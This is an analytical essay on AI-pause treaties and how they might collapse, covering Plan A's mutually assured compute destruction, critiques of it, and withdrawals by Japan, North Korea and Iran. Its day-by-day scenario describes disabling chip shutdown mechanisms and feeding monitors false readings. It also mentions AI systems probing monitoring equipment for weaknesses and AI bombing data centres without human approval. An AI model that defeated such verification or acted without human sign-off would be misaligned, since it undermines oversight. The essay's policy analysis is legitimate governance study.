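The danger also grows with time, because Plan A restricts research but lets both countries keep building data centres. Forethought calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final race to superintelligence about five times as fast. Gan's rule, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute, gives a smaller but still alarming speed-up.

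| Year of collapse | Compute, compared with 2030 | Length of a race that would have taken a year in 2030 | The same, by Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 15 days | about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 15 hours | about 4 days |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation from both rules. Some research steps do not go faster with more chips, such as when engineers must wait for one training run to finish before they can design the next. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project more cautiously describes a restarted race with perhaps 10 or 100 times the compute it would otherwise have had.

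Knowledge builds up along with chips. Because Plan A makes companies publish their research, a country that left could immediately start using every method the governments had banned as too dangerous. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to join the race.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race would have been. Forethought points out that if that race had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the chance was only 10%, perhaps because a compute shortage would have kept progress gradual, a pause that ends badly could create a new danger.

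### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A's remedy is to make the new chips easy to destroy, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, where neither could defend them against the other. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government, so either government can shut down the other's chips by stopping the messages.

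*Five counterintuitive insights* expresses the hope that nobody would have to fire a missile. If the agreement collapsed, American staff would destroy their own chips before leaving Mongolia so that China could not take them, and Chinese staff would do the same in Canada. If the sites were farther from the rival, the two armies might fight over them, or one side might manage to keep its own. Both governments might also decide that destroying the other's chips was not worth it.

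Each country would keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", outside this arrangement, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States would hold about 80% of the reserved chips and China about 8%. If a party withdrew, the two would in principle be back where they started, and any new race would go no faster than the one they had avoided.

However, researchers would keep their knowledge even if the chips were destroyed. Suppose the methods discovered during the pause make every chip ten times as productive. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a race using only the reserve chips would be five times as fast as in 2030 and would last about ten weeks instead of a year. China would also have learned most of what American researchers knew.

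### A collapse, day by day

In an invented example, the United States decides to leave in 2033. If everything works as planned, the crisis is short. On the first day, Washington announces the withdrawal and Beijing stops sending messages. The American chips shut down when the last message expires. American staff destroy them on the second day, and Chinese staff in Canada follow on the third. By the end of the week, both governments are unpacking their reserves. They are much poorer, but the gap between them is about the same as it was in 2030.

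Forethought expects a country that had prepared to tamper with the inspectors' equipment, start the research secretly, copy the results home as it went and get ready to defend its data centres. The table follows that plan. The race would take about 15 days, so each day of research would achieve about as much as 25 days at the 2030 pace.

| Day | Events | American progress, in days of research at 2030 speed |
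|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technicians have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism and fed the monitors false readings. Forbidden research begins. | 25 |
| 3 | Chinese inspectors notice that the power use does not match the declared work. Washington blames a faulty sensor. | 75 |
| 4 | Washington announces that it is leaving, and flies troops to Mongolia. | 100 |
| 7 | Beijing's advisers still disagree about how far the research has got and whether to attack. | 175 |
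| 8 | China destroys the American data centres, and the United States destroys the Chinese ones. | 200 |

The attack comes a week before the Americans would have finished, but they have already copied their results home. They therefore have only 165 days of work left at the old speed, while China has all 365 days left and a tenth as many chips. Every day Beijing hesitated added 25 days to the American lead. In 2040, the race might have ended before the inspectors noticed anything.

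The "continue" messages could even help the country that leaves. Once it had disabled the mechanism on its own chips, it could shut down its rival's chips by no longer sending the messages. But it might prefer to keep sending them, since a rival whose data centres were still running would have more to lose by attacking.

### Whether China would order the attack

Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough. A government might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests training all AI systems to refuse such work, but admits that the people who strengthen the equipment need to look for the same weaknesses. A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems. Such verification would shorten the first three days of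 the example, but not the next four.

Destroying the data centres quickly may also be difficult if the leaver has moved in troops and disabled the shutdown mechanism. One precaution would be to ban American forces from the whole region around the American sites, and to do the same for China. This gets harder once a third party has enough compute to race. If Europe had some data centres near the United States and others near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy those American forces could not reach, and China and Europe might then race together.

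Forethought worries most that the victim would choose not to attack. Fear of retaliation would protect a cheat, and China's share of compute gives it another reason to hold back. In 2040 under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but a tenth as much if both lost their data centres and returned to their reserves. An attack meant to stop the Americans from winning could therefore leave China with a worse chance of catching up.

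It would also be economically ruinous. A country with its chip factories intact could soon replace its chips, and a country with its robots intact could soon rebuild the factories. The attacker would therefore have to destroy the other side's chips, factories and robots, and would lose its own in return. In Plan A, these would make up most of the physical economy by the mid-2030s. Forethought notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying everything. The threat is believable only while leaders remain convinced that a fast race would probably end in catastrophe, and their successors may not share that conviction.

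Forethought suggests, as one fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the days of hesitation, but it would also remove a person's chance to notice a false alarm. It would be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described in November 2026, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

Forethought would rather limit the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods, which would leave much less unused compute to speed up a new race. The plan takes the opposite approach, partly to keep better methods from secret projects and partly because spare compute lets companies use safer but less efficient designs. Forethought accepts both advantages and is not sure which approach is safer. Its best argument for starting with few chips is that governments could easily add more later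 but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing data centres.

### Why governments might refuse the arrangement

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerable data centres may make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. The data centres in Mongolia and Canada would be valuable but would not survive an attack, so each government might want to act first in a crisis, or might destroy them after a false alarm. Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree to become targets.

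*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that governments would not know when to act. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, while the only sign of a forbidden breakthrough might be that a panel of experts, who often disagree, now thinks one is likely. A government could also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on them than America's did, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Forethought's argument about reserves points the other way, and which effect is larger would depend on whether the two countries were using the chips to compete for superintelligence or to run their economies.

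Both critics also question what would hold the agreement together before anyone thought of leaving. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a party has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and its relative power change. Plan A gives China time to catch up and access to American methods, which may be what makes Washington leave. According to the essay on the deal, the plan also has no procedure for settling an ordinary dispute. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. The essay compares this to the Cuban missile crisis and questions whether the plan relies on having such confrontations regularly.

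One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but that even the loose version would improve on a race with no transparency. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign, since they would be accepting a definite danger from each other in place of a vague one from AI.

### Harder to leave, or easier to match

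A draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop the most advanced AI development and bring AI chips under monitoring, leaving much less new compute for a race. A party could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its AI chips and its means of making them, under international supervision, so that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. The other parties could still act against it after it left.

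A government that wanted to leave in order to race would presumably refuse to hand over its chips. The notice period would then mainly serve as a warning, since the refusal would show the government's intent. The treaty's enforcement measures range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last step, destroying AI infrastructure.

These intermediate measures matter most when leaders suspect a forbidden project but cannot prove it. With the payoffs used earlier, restraint is worth 3, a race is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. Suppose leaders can only tolerate the project or end the agreement. If x is the chance that the project exists and will win, and restraint continues otherwise, toleration is worth 3(1 − x). Leaders do better to tolerate the project until x is above 67%. Now suppose they could also stop the project and save the agreement, with some loss, for a payoff of 2. They would then act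 once x passed 33%. A suspect can therefore get away with much more when its accuser's only possible response is a drastic one.

The June 2025 paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees considers chips with a built-in guard that can report how their owner uses them or enforce agreed rules. It argues that an agreement covering nearly all AI chips could be stable, given reasonable assumptions about what states want and how much they fear catastrophe. A country's gain from leaving suddenly depends on how fast the others could follow, and guards that only report leave the others more time to respond than guards that enforce rules. Suppose a country has secretly bypassed its own guards and a two-month lead is decisive. Leaving gives it only a temporary advantage if the others can unlock their chips in one month, but a decisive lead if they need three.

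The same reasoning applies to Plan A's "continue" messages. They would stop a country that left without preparing, but a country that had prepared could use them to turn off its rival's chips. Reporting alone avoids this danger, but it does not help a country that is already far behind, because that country would still have less compute if it restarted when the leader did.

### Japan, North Korea and Iran

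Past withdrawals show how governments have used notice periods and how quickly others responded.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Preparation beforehand | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties | Two years, from 29 December 1934 | Early design work on an oversized battleship, and plans to convert other ships into aircraft carriers | The United States expanded its fleet programme in 1938 and 1940 |
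| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, from 12 March 1993 | A small amount of separated plutonium | A freeze agreed with the United States in October 1994 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | One day, from 10 January 2003 | About 8,000 used fuel rods, and the expulsion of inspectors | UN nuclear sanctions in October 2006 |
| Iran, 2015 nuclear agreement | Announced in steps, from 8 May 2019 | More capacity to make advanced centrifuges | Israeli and American bombing in June 2025 |

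The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. Japanese naval leaders resented this ratio. Japan followed the treaty's withdrawal terms exactly, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. The limits expired at the end of that year. In November 1937, behind screens that hid the work, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

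The United States had two years' warning, and *Yamato* took about four years to build. Yet most of the ships that Congress ordered in 1940 were unfinished when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The American buildup came too late to prevent the war, though in time to win it, and it may have made Japan more eager to attack. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Powell describes this kind of shift in power, in which the side about to decline does better to fight early. A party that leaves an AI agreement may have the same motive if its rival is catching up quickly.

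North Korea's first attempt to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a dispute with inspectors, who had found in 1992 that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next spring, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor, and American officials considered bombing the site. An agreement that October froze plutonium production for eight years, though North Korea may already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

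In January 2003, less than two weeks after expelling the inspectors, North Korea claimed that only one day remained of its earlier notice period for withdrawal. The fuel rods from 1994 had stayed in sealed storage throughout the freeze, and North Korea soon extracted enough plutonium from them for several bombs. The UN Security Council imposed no nuclear sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and almost four years after it announced its withdrawal.

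The stored rods are the closest historical parallel to compute built up during a pause. The freeze stopped North Korea from using the rods but left them in the country, so it only had to remove the seals when it withdrew. If they had been stored in another country, as Plan A proposes for new data centres, North Korea would have gained much less by withdrawing. But it would presumably have been harder to persuade to sign.

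### Iran's step-by-step withdrawal

The United States was the first party to leave the 2015 Iranian nuclear agreement. In May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, President Trump announced that he was withdrawing and would restore American sanctions. Iran stayed in, but a year later it began to abandon the limits one at a time. Before each of the first few steps, it gave the other parties 60 days to relieve the pressure on its economy, and it said it could reverse all the steps.

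| Date | Step | Estimated breakout time around then |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2019 | Iran keeps to the limits | about 12 months |
| July 2019 | It exceeds the limits on its uranium stockpile and level of enrichment | slightly less |
| January 2020 | It says it will no longer observe any limit on enrichment | three to four months |
| January to April 2021 | It enriches uranium to 20% and then to 60% | two to three months |
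| February 2023 | No new step, but the stockpile keeps growing | about 12 days |

Building the bomb itself would take longer. But the response window under the agreement had shrunk from a year to less than two weeks, and most of that loss had happened by January 2020, a year before Iran began enriching uranium to 20%.

The European parties could respond by restoring all the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted, but this would probably have ended the agreement. They began its formal dispute process in January 2020 but did not move to restore the sanctions until August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iran had not built a weapon, so in that sense the attack came in time. But for more than two years Iran could have produced enough uranium for one within about two weeks, and the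 delay did no greater harm mainly because Iran chose not to. After the bombing, inspectors could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

An AI agreement could erode in the same way. A government might raise its limit on training runs a little, then delay inspectors' visits, and later let one laboratory use a banned method for medical research. Suppose each step shortened the response window by a fifth. A 12-month window would shrink to 9.6 months after one step, 7.7 after two and 6.1 after three. The third step would remove less than seven weeks, but it would take the window below the critical length of 6.9 months in Gan's main example.

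Plan A's threat is badly suited to staged withdrawal. No government would destroy most of its own economy because a rival had delayed some inspections by a week, and the rival would know it. Smaller penalties, like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would fit small violations better. Friedman prefers limited obligations and reversible concessions, which would also let a government answer each step by withdrawing a concession of similar value. This can fail too, as the case of Iran shows. The United States had restored its sanctions before Iran took its first step, so it had little left to withdraw.

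No published AI scenario seems to follow a staged withdrawal from beginning to end. Neither treaty in *AI 2027* breaks down through a party abandoning its limits one by one, and Scher and Thiergart's three short stories stop soon after the parties agree. Plan A includes serious degradation in its estimate of how often such a deal would fail, but in its main story the deal lasts until 2040. Its 2031 dispute over AI that keeps learning comes closest to a staged withdrawal. Xi gives way, but if he had refused the ban and let the Chinese company continue, the United States would have had to decide whether to end the agreement over one new training method.
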